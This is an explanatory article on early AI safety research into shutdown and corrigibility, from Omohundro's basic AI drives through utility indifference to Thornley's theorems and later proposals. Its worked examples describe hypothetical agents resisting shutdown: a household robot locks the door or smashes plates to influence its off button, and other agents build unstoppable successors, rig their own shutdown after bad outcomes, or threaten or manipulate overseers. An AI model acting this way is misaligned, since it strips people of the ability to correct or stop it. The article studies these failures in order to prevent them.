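# Interruptible, ignorant, inconsistent and bounded agents in early AI safety research

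## What the four words mean and whom they describe

In artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything, machine or person, that researchers model as choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. Textbooks usually start from an idealised agent that knows how its world works, has consistent preferences, can compute the best action however much calculation that takes, and is never overridden. In 2015 and 2016 a small group of researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, studied agents for which one of these assumptions fails. The titles of their papers call these agents *interruptible*, *ignorant*, *inconsistent* or *bounded*.

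Some researchers studied how to build a learning machine that does not learn to prevent people from stopping it. Others studied how a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do, given that people are often misinformed, abandon their plans and think only a limited number of steps ahead. More mathematical work concerned machines that have limited computing power but must still reason about themselves and one another.

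### Where the work came from

A handful of institutions produced most of this research, and some researchers had ties to more than one. Owain Evans, who studied how machines could learn human preferences, and Stuart Armstrong, who studied shutdown, both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and wrote with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. Evans's co-authors Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman were at Stanford. A separate group at the University of California, Berkeley, modeled preference learning as a game between a person and a robot.

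Much of the money came through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research after its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also contributed. The institute announced its first awards that July. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants were to share about $7 million. Three of the projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and another award went to Benja Fallenstein at MIRI. The Future of Humanity Institute also shared a larger award with a Cambridge centre for both policy and technical research, according to Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term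 impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015).

Evans's own grant was $227,212. The project summary, which Kumar (2016) reproduced in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, proposed algorithms that learn preferences from people who plan badly and act on impulse. It also raised the broader question of whether such methods could teach a machine all of human values.

### A household robot

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as which room a household robot is in. An *action* is something the robot can do next. In the living room, it can tidy up or go to the kitchen, where it can wash dishes. A *policy* is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number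 to each step. In this example, tidying earns 1 per step, washing dishes earns 2, and walking to the kitchen earns 0. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of step-by-step choice.

Choosing the rewards is harder than it looks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

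To compare one course of action with another, the robot needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. *Decision Processes*, part of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the usual recipe, *discounting*:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. One can also read γ as the probability that the agent is still running at the next step. With γ = 0.9, tidying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Washing dishes forever is worth 20, but the walk to the kitchen uses up one step, so setting off is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the robot should go. With γ = 0.4, tidying is worth about 1.7 and setting off for the kitchen about 1.3, so the robot should stay. A *value function* gives such totals for every state under a given policy, and an *optimal policy* is one that no other policy beats in any state.

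Suppose the kitchen door may be locked. If it is, the robot loses a step and returns to tidying, which makes the attempt worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot puts the chance of an open door at one half, the attempt has an *expected utility* of 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5, still better than 10. *Utility* is the score of a whole outcome, whereas rewards arrive step by step. The robot then notices that no light shows under the door. Suppose this darkness has a probability of 0.1 when the door is open and 0.9 when it is locked. *Bayesian updating* multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to one. The products are 0.05 for open and 0.45 for locked, so the chance of an open door drops to 0.1. The attempt is now worth 9.9, which is less than 10, so the robot should stay and tidy.

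The robot's owner is less exact. Researchers commonly model human decisions as *softmax choice*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × expected utility). If coffee is worth one unit more than tea to the owner and α is 1, the owner picks coffee on 73% of mornings. At α = 3 the figure is 95%, and at α = 0 it is 50%. Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. The formula is still in common use. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) applies it to human behaviour and treats the parameter, there called β, as a measure of how consistently a person decides.

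*Inverse reinforcement learning* reasons in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward. If the owner takes coffee on nine mornings in ten and α is 1, the difference in reward between coffee and tea must be about 2.2 units, the natural logarithm of 9. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Much of the later trouble comes from the assumption that the behaviour is optimal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also points out that a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee should not come to want coffee itself.

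### The ideal agent, and what each word removes

The case for describing an agent by a single utility function rests on a theorem. *Foundations of Computational Agents*, the Poole and Mackworth textbook, lists six conditions on preferences. For example, an agent must be able to compare any two outcomes and must prefer a larger chance of the better one. An agent that meets all six behaves as though it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The proof gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0, then sets the rest by comparing them with gambles between those two. If coffee is the best breakfast, nothing at all is the worst, and someone is indifferent between tea for certain and a 70% chance of coffee with a 30% chance of nothing, then tea has a utility of 0.7.

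The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* notes that this model can be read as an ideal to which agents should aspire or as a description of how they behave. The first reading is natural for a robot under construction, but the second matters more for its owner, and the model is often wrong as a description. Some of the four words belong to the first reading and some to the second, so they are easy to misread when they appear together.

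*Interruptible* describes a machine one builds, and it drops the assumption that nobody overrides the agent. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), consider a robot with a red button that lets a human operator force it to follow a different policy for a while. A *safely* interruptible robot is, roughly, one that learns in the long run to act as if it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been. This is harder to achieve than making the robot mechanically stoppable, because a robot that learns from experience will also learn from being stopped.

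An *ignorant* agent lacks full knowledge, but the word has two mostly unrelated uses. In Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), the ignorant agents are people with false or incomplete beliefs, and a machine watching them has to allow for that. Other researchers proposed machines that are deliberately ignorant of some fact, in the sense that it plays no part in their decisions even if they have it on record. The safely interruptible robot is similar, since it has been interrupted many times but acts as though it won't be interrupted again. Ordinary uncertainty, like the robot's doubt about the kitchen door, fits neither use, because the robot uses all the evidence about the door that it can get.

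*Inconsistent* means lacking stable preferences and, like the first use of *ignorant*, mostly describes people. A time-inconsistent agent makes plans and later abandons them although it has learned nothing new. An owner who sets the alarm for a run every evening and switches it off every morning is inconsistent. An owner who stays in bed after hearing that the gym has closed is consistent, because new information changed the plan.

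A *bounded* agent has limited computation. *Decision Processes* describes a robot with four possible moves on a ten-by-ten grid, for which there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Standard algorithms find the best policy without listing them all, but they need a complete and correct description of the world. A robot that has to learn how its world behaves while acting in it has no comparably efficient way to compute the exact optimum. Researchers also apply the word to people. In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans classes forgetting and short-range planning as "cognitive bounds", separate from biases such as time inconsistency. A 2015 workshop at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, brought together computer scientists working on the best use of limited computation and psychologists who suspected that the same principles explain human thought.

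### When a machine takes errors for wishes

Human shortcomings become a safety problem when a machine acts on what it infers from people's behaviour. Suppose the owner prefers ordinary coffee to decaffeinated by 2.2 units, but somebody has swapped the labels on the jars without the owner knowing. The owner now drinks decaffeinated coffee on nine mornings in ten. A robot that assumes the owner knows what is in each jar concludes that the owner prefers decaffeinated by 2.2 units, which is the correct size of the preference but the wrong direction. Another hundred mornings of the same behaviour will make the robot more certain of its mistake.

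Softmax choice does not prevent this. It treats errors as random deviations from the best action, which average out. Evans and colleagues object that human errors are systematic, and that someone who repeatedly misses a preferred option because of a bias will look like someone who does not prefer it. Their example is a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model of this person could predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values, so predictive accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, is not enough to judge such a model. The example assumes that the regret is sincere and should be given more weight than the craving, neither of which can be established from behaviour alone.

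Limits on planning lead to the same kind of mistake about people's preferences. According to the summary of Evans's project, people often choose worse routes than Google Maps does because they can't compare as many paths in their heads. A robot that overlooks this will wrongly infer that its owner prefers a congested route. Evans reports that the error in inferred preferences can grow arbitrarily large in simple, everyday decision problems, and that a method that models the bias or bound can recover the true preferences.

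### Why a machine with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown

The other danger does not depend on human error. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed, even if those goals were harmless. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasons that the robot can play no more chess once it is switched off, so it will rate any action that leads to being switched off very low and will act to stay on.

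Suppose the household robot is washing dishes in the kitchen, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and its owner is coming to switch it off. If it carries on, it earns 2 for this step and nothing afterwards. If it spends the step locking the kitchen door, it earns nothing now but can then wash dishes forever, which is worth 18. So it locks the door, without any fear or wish to live. The argument requires a goal that continued operation serves, a model of the world that includes the switch, and an available action that keeps the switch from being pressed. The robot must also give enough weight to future reward. In this example, it locks the door only if γ is above one half, and a way of resisting that gave up more reward would raise that threshold.

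Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalls audience members who stood up red in the face, and critics who said that his argument treated machines as human or held only for evolved creatures. Neither complaint addresses the arithmetic in his argument. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, makes a better objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves and positions that the program searches. Unplugging is not a move in chess, so the program cannot plan against it however much computing power it has.

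This reply seems right for a conventional chess program, and Omohundro's choice of example invites it. It is much weaker for a robot whose states include rooms, people and switches, and the post also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space. Orseau and Armstrong are concerned with machines that learn by trial and error. Over many repetitions, such a machine may collect more reward when the button does not work, and so learn to disable it without foreseeing anything.

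The scope of the conclusion is less clear than the talk suggests. Omohundro argued there that almost every sufficiently powerful system will end up maximising a utility function, because any other pattern of preferences leaves it open to exploitation. This is a prediction about how systems develop, not a theorem, and it is much stronger than the shutdown argument requires. The paper's abstract is more qualified, defining a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro also allowed for exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems. Omohundro had seen no evidence that designing safe goals is extremely hard, but warned that simple proposals for counteracting the drives tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

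## Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button

The household robot has a reason to keep its owner away from the off switch. Its designers could guard the switch, but a capable robot might get past the guard. *Utility indifference* is a correction to the utility function meant to remove the robot's reason. It makes an agent expect the same utility whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. The correction works as designed, but it also gives the agent new reasons to misbehave.

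### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a guard ready to blow it up at the first hint of betrayal. This is little protection against a very capable AI, because the AI will first take control of the explosives or the guard. If the AI did not care whether the explosives went off, it would gain nothing by seizing the detonator, and doing so would make its plan more complicated and more likely to fail.

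One could try to set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of a successful betrayal. But that requires knowing how much utility the AI assigns to betrayal, and anyone who knew that would simply set it to zero or lower. Armstrong's method avoids the problem. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that very probably comes out as X = 1 and sets off the explosives. Sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group, let U₁ be the average utility of the worlds where X = 1 and U₀ the average where X = 0. Then replace the original utility u with

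v = u − U₁ + U₀ in worlds where X = 1,

and leave it unchanged everywhere else. If the explosion worlds average 0 and the others average 10, every explosion world gains 10 and both averages become 10. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before X no longer depend on how likely X = 1 is.

Armstrong was cautious about putting this into practice because people are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds into the right groups, and letting the AI do it is dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the correction but defeat its purpose, for example by raising the utility of betrayal in worlds where X never happens.

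### Corrigibility and the three-step model

Armstrong returned to the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), written with Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. They call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible agent also doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, and it stays correctable as it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

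"Corrigibility" argues that two easy ways to make an agent corrigible are unpromising. Penalties for deception still leave the agent a reason to look for forms of deception they don't cover. The paper compares such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, to fight the heating coil. Making the agent uncertain about its goal isn't enough either, because the programmers may have made a mistake in the rule for resolving that uncertainty. For example, an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs work best, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

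Soares and colleagues therefore studied the *shutdown problem*, a small and crude case of correction, in a model with three steps. The agent takes a first action, a₁. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally it takes a second action, a₂. The programmers supply a normal utility function, U_N, which is their first and possibly mistaken attempt to state what they want. They also supply a shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

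1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. The agent builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The model assumes that U_S has already been specified, although Soares and colleagues admit that safe shutdown is hard to define. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of all its machinery at once.

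### Why a fixed payoff for shutdown fails

The obvious combination uses U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. In an invented example, U_S assigns a fixed value c to shutting down after a press and less to anything else, and the household robot has three possible first actions. If it carries on with the dishes, its owner has an even chance of pressing the button. Locking the kitchen door cuts that chance to 10% but means one unit less housework. Smashing plates until the owner comes running raises the chance to 90% and also means one unit less housework.

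| First action | Chance of a press | Utility without a press | Expected utility, c = 5 | Expected utility, c = 10 | Expected utility, c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 50% | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Lock the door | 10% | 9 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Smash plates | 90% | 9 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If shutdown pays 5, the robot locks the door. If it pays 15, the robot smashes plates. Soares and colleagues proved both halves in general. Take any action that costs the agent something under U_N but makes a press less likely. By Theorem 1, there is a threshold for c below which the agent prefers this action to its ordinary one. The threshold is

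v − qχ/δ,

where v is the utility of the manipulative action without a press, χ is its cost compared with the ordinary action, q is the ordinary chance of no press, and δ is how much the manipulation adds to that chance. For the locked door this gives 9 − 0.5 × 1/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 is the mirror image for actions that make a press more likely, and the robot starts smashing plates once c exceeds 10.25.

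The robot uses neither trick when the payoff c is between 7.75 and 10.25, but this range shrinks as the loss from manipulation gets smaller. If each trick reduces the robot's total by 0.1 units instead of 1, c must lie between about 9.8 and 10.0. Only a payoff of 10, exactly what the robot can earn if nobody presses the button, stays safe however small that loss gets. Setting c too high may be more alarming than setting it too low, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers will press it.

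No constant keeps the agent indifferent for long, because the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. The money lets it achieve much more under U_N, so it now has a reason to prevent its shutdown.

### The correction term

The remedy is to let the payoff move with the agent's prospects. Without a press, U equals U_N. After a press, U equals U_S + f(a₁), where

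f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term on the right adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. After a press, the expectation of U is E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁]. That is also the expectation of U without a press, so the overall expectation of U given a₁ does not depend on the chance of a press.

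If shutting down is worth 5 under U_S, the correction is 5 for carrying on with the dishes and 4 for locking the door or smashing plates. Carrying on is then worth 10 and either trick is worth 9, whether or not the button is pressed, so the robot carries on.

The term f is the same for every second action, so it cannot affect which one the agent picks. This keeps the definition from being circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. It follows (Theorem 3) that after a press the agent chooses exactly as a maximiser of U_S would, and so shuts down. By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers the first action with the higher value of E[U_N | no press; a₁], and will not give up any of that value to change the odds of a press. By Theorem 5, it chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it were certain that nobody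 would press the button. If nobody does, the agent goes on maximising U_N.

Making the agent indifferent to its shutdown button ensures that it obeys and, on one reading, that it remains useful in ordinary operation. It also rules out the kind of manipulation shown in the table. Orseau and Armstrong's work on safely interruptible agents extends this approach to machines that learn over many steps.

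### Successors that nobody can stop

An agent that plans as though nobody will press the button has no incentive to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. Making the machines halt on a shutdown command would take a little extra effort, which the agent has no reason to make.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stoppable machines yield 9.9 under U_N and unstoppable ones yield 10. If someone presses the button, stoppable machines score 0 under U_S, while unstoppable ones score −1,000 because they keep swinging their loads around. The correction is 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 for stoppable machines and 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 for unstoppable ones. After a press, the agent therefore receives 0 + 9.9 = 9.9 if it built stoppable machines and −1,000 + 1,010 = 10 if it built unstoppable ones, so it builds the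 unstoppable ones. Theorem 6 shows more generally that the agent accepts an arbitrarily large loss under U_S for any gain under U_N, however small.

The correction compensates the agent for damage it has done to its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues considered this hard to fix, since compensation is central to the method. They report that a later version by Armstrong avoids this failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and accept bad gambles. They also saw a conflict between the desiderata. An agent that maximises U_N in everything except shutdown will not use any resources to stay stoppable, while one that puts preserving its shutdown above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still works.

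### Managing the news

The other failure is that the agent may arrange for its own shutdown button to be pressed when the outcome is bad. For example, an agent is about to see a fair coin toss, worth 10 under U_N for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The corrected agent values each action at E[U_N | no press]. If it watches, heads and tails are equally likely, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10, and the agent builds it.

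The arm has no influence on the coin, which still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm shuts the agent down, but the correction credits the agent with the 10 it would have expected without a press. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as a policy of "managing the news".

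A small arm and a coin are harmless, but by the same reasoning the agent would favour wild gambles in which it arranges its own shutdown after every outcome except the best. It can also have a reason to prevent a press. If an arm would press the button on heads, the agent has a reason to remove the arm, and if the programmers tend to press the button when something happens that U_N rates very highly, it has a reason to change the programmers. An agent with no access to its button could commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad luck, so that people shut it down. Utility indifference therefore does not rule out preventing or causing a press, even though the agent won't sacrifice any utility merely to change the odds of one.

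A designer could instead give the two cases fixed weights, say 75% for no press and 25% for a press, whatever the real odds are. *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that an agent built this way would buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then behave as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning might help with the news problem. In a proposal by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor, the agent works out what would happen if something from outside set the button to pressed or unpressed, regardless of what normally causes a press. Setting the button to unpressed this way leaves the coin at even odds, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and any resources spent building it make it the worse choice.

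A version of this method called *causal indifference* adds two expected values: U_N with the button set to unpressed, and U_S with the button set to pressed. In the construction example, stoppable machines score 9.9 + 0 and unstoppable ones 10 − 1,000, so the agent now builds machines that halt. According to Arbital, this version has its own drawback, which is that the agent ignores real correlations between the button and the rest of the world, and might assign almost no probability to the world it is actually in.

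### Human control as a property of behaviour

Removing an incentive is not the same as keeping people in control. An agent with no interest in the instructions it receives also has no interest in whether they rest on good information. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore started from the outcome and asked how an agent must behave for its user to control when it shuts down. Their example is a chatbot whose makers trained it to keep its user talking for as long as possible. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

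- *Obedience*: if the user asks for shutdown, the agent and any subagents certainly shut down. This must hold even for requests that the user would never in fact make.
- *Vigilance*: the agent ensures that the user asks for shutdown whenever, on the information the user has, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than stopping it.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down has an expected utility of at least zero, the neutral level. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

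An obedient and cautious agent with a vigilant user does no harm in expectation. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant user asks for shutdown and the obedient agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Caution guarantees that stopping itself is not harmful in expectation.

The definition keeps two of the five desiderata in full, obedience and stoppable successors. It rules out deceiving or threatening the user to avoid shutdown, but not every kind of manipulation. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating its user into giving it more computing power, so long as the user is better off overall. The definition also permits unnecessary shutdown requests, so it doesn't stop an agent from provoking them. It doesn't require the agent to be useful either, so designers would have to add that requirement separately.

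Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent shut down when it should. A shutdown-aligned chatbot could manipulate its user into giving the wrong instruction, work out what the user really wants, and then do the opposite of what the user said. It would shut down whenever it should, but a user who wanted it to obey would have no control over it.

The definition also allows a comparison of methods. Utility indifference achieves only a weaker version of it, and only if no first action can remove the agent's ability to obey, a condition that fails in the construction machinery case. Causal indifference achieves the full version, but only if an agent with no interest in the user's instructions will leave the user vigilant. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions, and it works whenever some policy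 can meet them. Applying it directly requires the user's true utility function, and they concede that anyone who had that could just build an agent to maximise it, so their contribution is mainly a precise definition of the goal rather than a method for achieving it.

### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The trouble may lie in having orderly preferences at all, rather than in any particular correction. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that do not assume the agent maximises expected utility. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, neither prevents nor causes a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements keep four of the five desiderata, leaving out the one that the agent's successors can also be shut down.

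In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions, most of them modest. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of getting the outcome it prefers. Under these conditions, an agent that would rather stay on reliably tries to prevent a press, and one that would rather be off reliably tries to cause one. One of the conditions is that the agent has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself, and this condition looks the easiest to break. Thornley doubts that training such an aversion would give real assurance, because tampering is a complicated concept and engineers understand AI systems too poorly to be confident that the aversion is general and strong enough.

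The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent can rarely lack a preference between staying on and shutting down if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts before it shuts down, either early or late, and always prefers more facts when the shutdown time is the same. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer three facts with a late shutdown to three with an early one, because it prefers three late facts to two. Each early outcome can therefore match at most one late outcome, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one outcome and so cares whether the button is pressed.

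The Third Theorem concerns agents patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose an agent prefers discovering four facts today and eight tomorrow to discovering five each day, and prefers five each day to five today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers the first option to the last, so it will give up a fact today to avoid being shut down. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

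Thornley responds by giving up completeness. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after a small improvement to one. For example, someone torn between two careers may stay torn after one employer offers slightly more money. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. The fact-finding agent can then prefer five facts to four whenever the shutdown time is the same, yet have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. Together with other conditions, POST implies that the agent considers how well it would do at each possible length but ignores how likely each length is. It should therefore not spend resources to hasten or delay shutdown.

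Critics have doubted that such preferences would last. An agent with gaps in its preferences might swap five facts and a late shutdown for three facts and an early one, then swap that for four facts and a late shutdown, and end up worse off than it began. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit or modify themselves in ways that fill in the gaps. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that they need not follow such losing strategies. In this example, the agent could refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. But avoiding losing trades doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent could also avoid them by picking one plan at the start and sticking to it, and that plan might involve keeping people away from the button.

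The proposal has at least been tested in experiments. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe a training reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid and can delay their shutdown by stepping on a particular square. They measured *neutrality*, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to end up with each run length, and *usefulness*, the share of coins an agent collects out of those available for its run length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

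Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure of usefulness does not capture a large loss in performance. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a perfectly neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent always takes the long run and gets 100, yet both have perfect usefulness scores. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure departs from the everyday meaning of "usefulness". The objection is strongest where people would want the agent to extend its run. In other cases, the designers intended the agent to forgo the extra coins.

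### An agent that wants to shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose making shutdown an AI's only final goal, rather than making the AI indifferent to it, and then putting obstacles in the way. Its designers might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in exchange for useful work. The AI would work for people unless it learned to hack the safe, in which case it would switch itself off, so the goal also acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

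Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and easier to reward in training. Shutdown also ends the AI's activity, whereas an AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded and may keep using up resources to check. They acknowledge that training could instil a slightly different goal. For example, an AI that came to value pressing its shutdown button would have a reason to disconnect the button first so that it could keep pressing.

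Under this design, the agent still obeys the button and has no incentive to prevent a press. The design deliberately drops the requirement that the agent not cause a press, and the agent pursues its makers' aims only as a means to shutdown. This brings back the danger Soares and colleagues described, that an agent might threaten people so that they will switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson think the problem is less serious than it looks. They argue that trying to overpower humanity is a less reliable route to shutdown than attempting to shut down directly, and that people who notice such an attempt can always let the AI shut down. Giving in may prevent a fight, but it also makes threats an effective way for the agent to get what it wants.

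### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Another approach ranks the shutdown command above everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that a robot never block a shutdown its user has ordered or cause one the user has not. They also require that its preferences about shutdown be independent of its preferences about the task. They prove that the robot's utility must then be the sum of a task part and a shutdown part, and that the shutdown part must depend on what the user has ordered. In practice, the robot gets a bonus for complying with the order.

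The difficulty is choosing the size of the bonus. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 always outweighs it. But three such tasks together can be worth 30, and then 11 is too little. Since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the robot could no longer rank a good way of doing its task above a bad one.

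Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a *lexicographic* utility. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the order, and considers the task only to break ties. Such preferences are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no amount of success at the task makes up for disobedience. The paper's title refers to people's incomplete preferences, whereas Thornley's proposal gives incomplete preferences to the machine. People who have to choose between options they can't compare will choose erratically, and a robot that is certain about what a person wants may then stop deferring to them.

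The solution meets the requirements that Benavoli and colleagues set, but these are narrower than the original five. The user gives the order before the robot acts, so the robot has no chance to influence it. The robot also builds no successors. Benavoli and colleagues leave aside Thornley's result about agents that accept a loss now to control the button later.

Absolute priorities also cause problems under uncertainty. A robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown order is much clearer than a moral rule and that people can prepare for its effects, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. Even so, a robot unsure whether its off switch works would put any tiny improvement in the switch ahead of all its tasks, and so would check it endlessly,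 as Soares and colleagues warned.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also uses a lexicographic utility, which ranks preserving access to the switch and communicating truthfully above the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a change that designers can apply to any goal. According to the paper, the changed goal satisfies every desideratum on the original list except ensuring that the agent's successors can be stopped, which an extension addresses.

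### Does a machine need to be indifferent at all?

Thorstad questions whether the problem is as hard as these theorems suggest. In Thorstad's view, arguments about existential risk depend on whether an agent shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe, and whether it refrains from preventing such requests. Thorstad drops the requirement that the agent not cause its own shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Thorstad does not discuss repairing safety measures or keeping successors stoppable.

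Thorstad's main argument starts from the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would rather eat it than not, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running and still prefer to shut down once someone asks. A request also carries information, because people who urgently want to stop a machine have probably seen something wrong. An agent that cares about the same things they do may then conclude that continuing is the worse option. If it values respecting people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to tampering with the button after a request, so one of the conditions of Thornley's First Theorem fails.

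The reply is most convincing about obedience, but the corrected agent of 2015 already had a conditional preference of this kind and reliably shut down after its button was pressed. It failed earlier, when it chose what to build and which events would lead to a press. An agent that prefers to keep running unless someone objects may still have a reason to prevent objections. Thorstad answers that only an agent with little concern for human preferences would do this, and that Thornley's case for the difficulty of perfect alignment falls well short of showing that agents will have so little concern.

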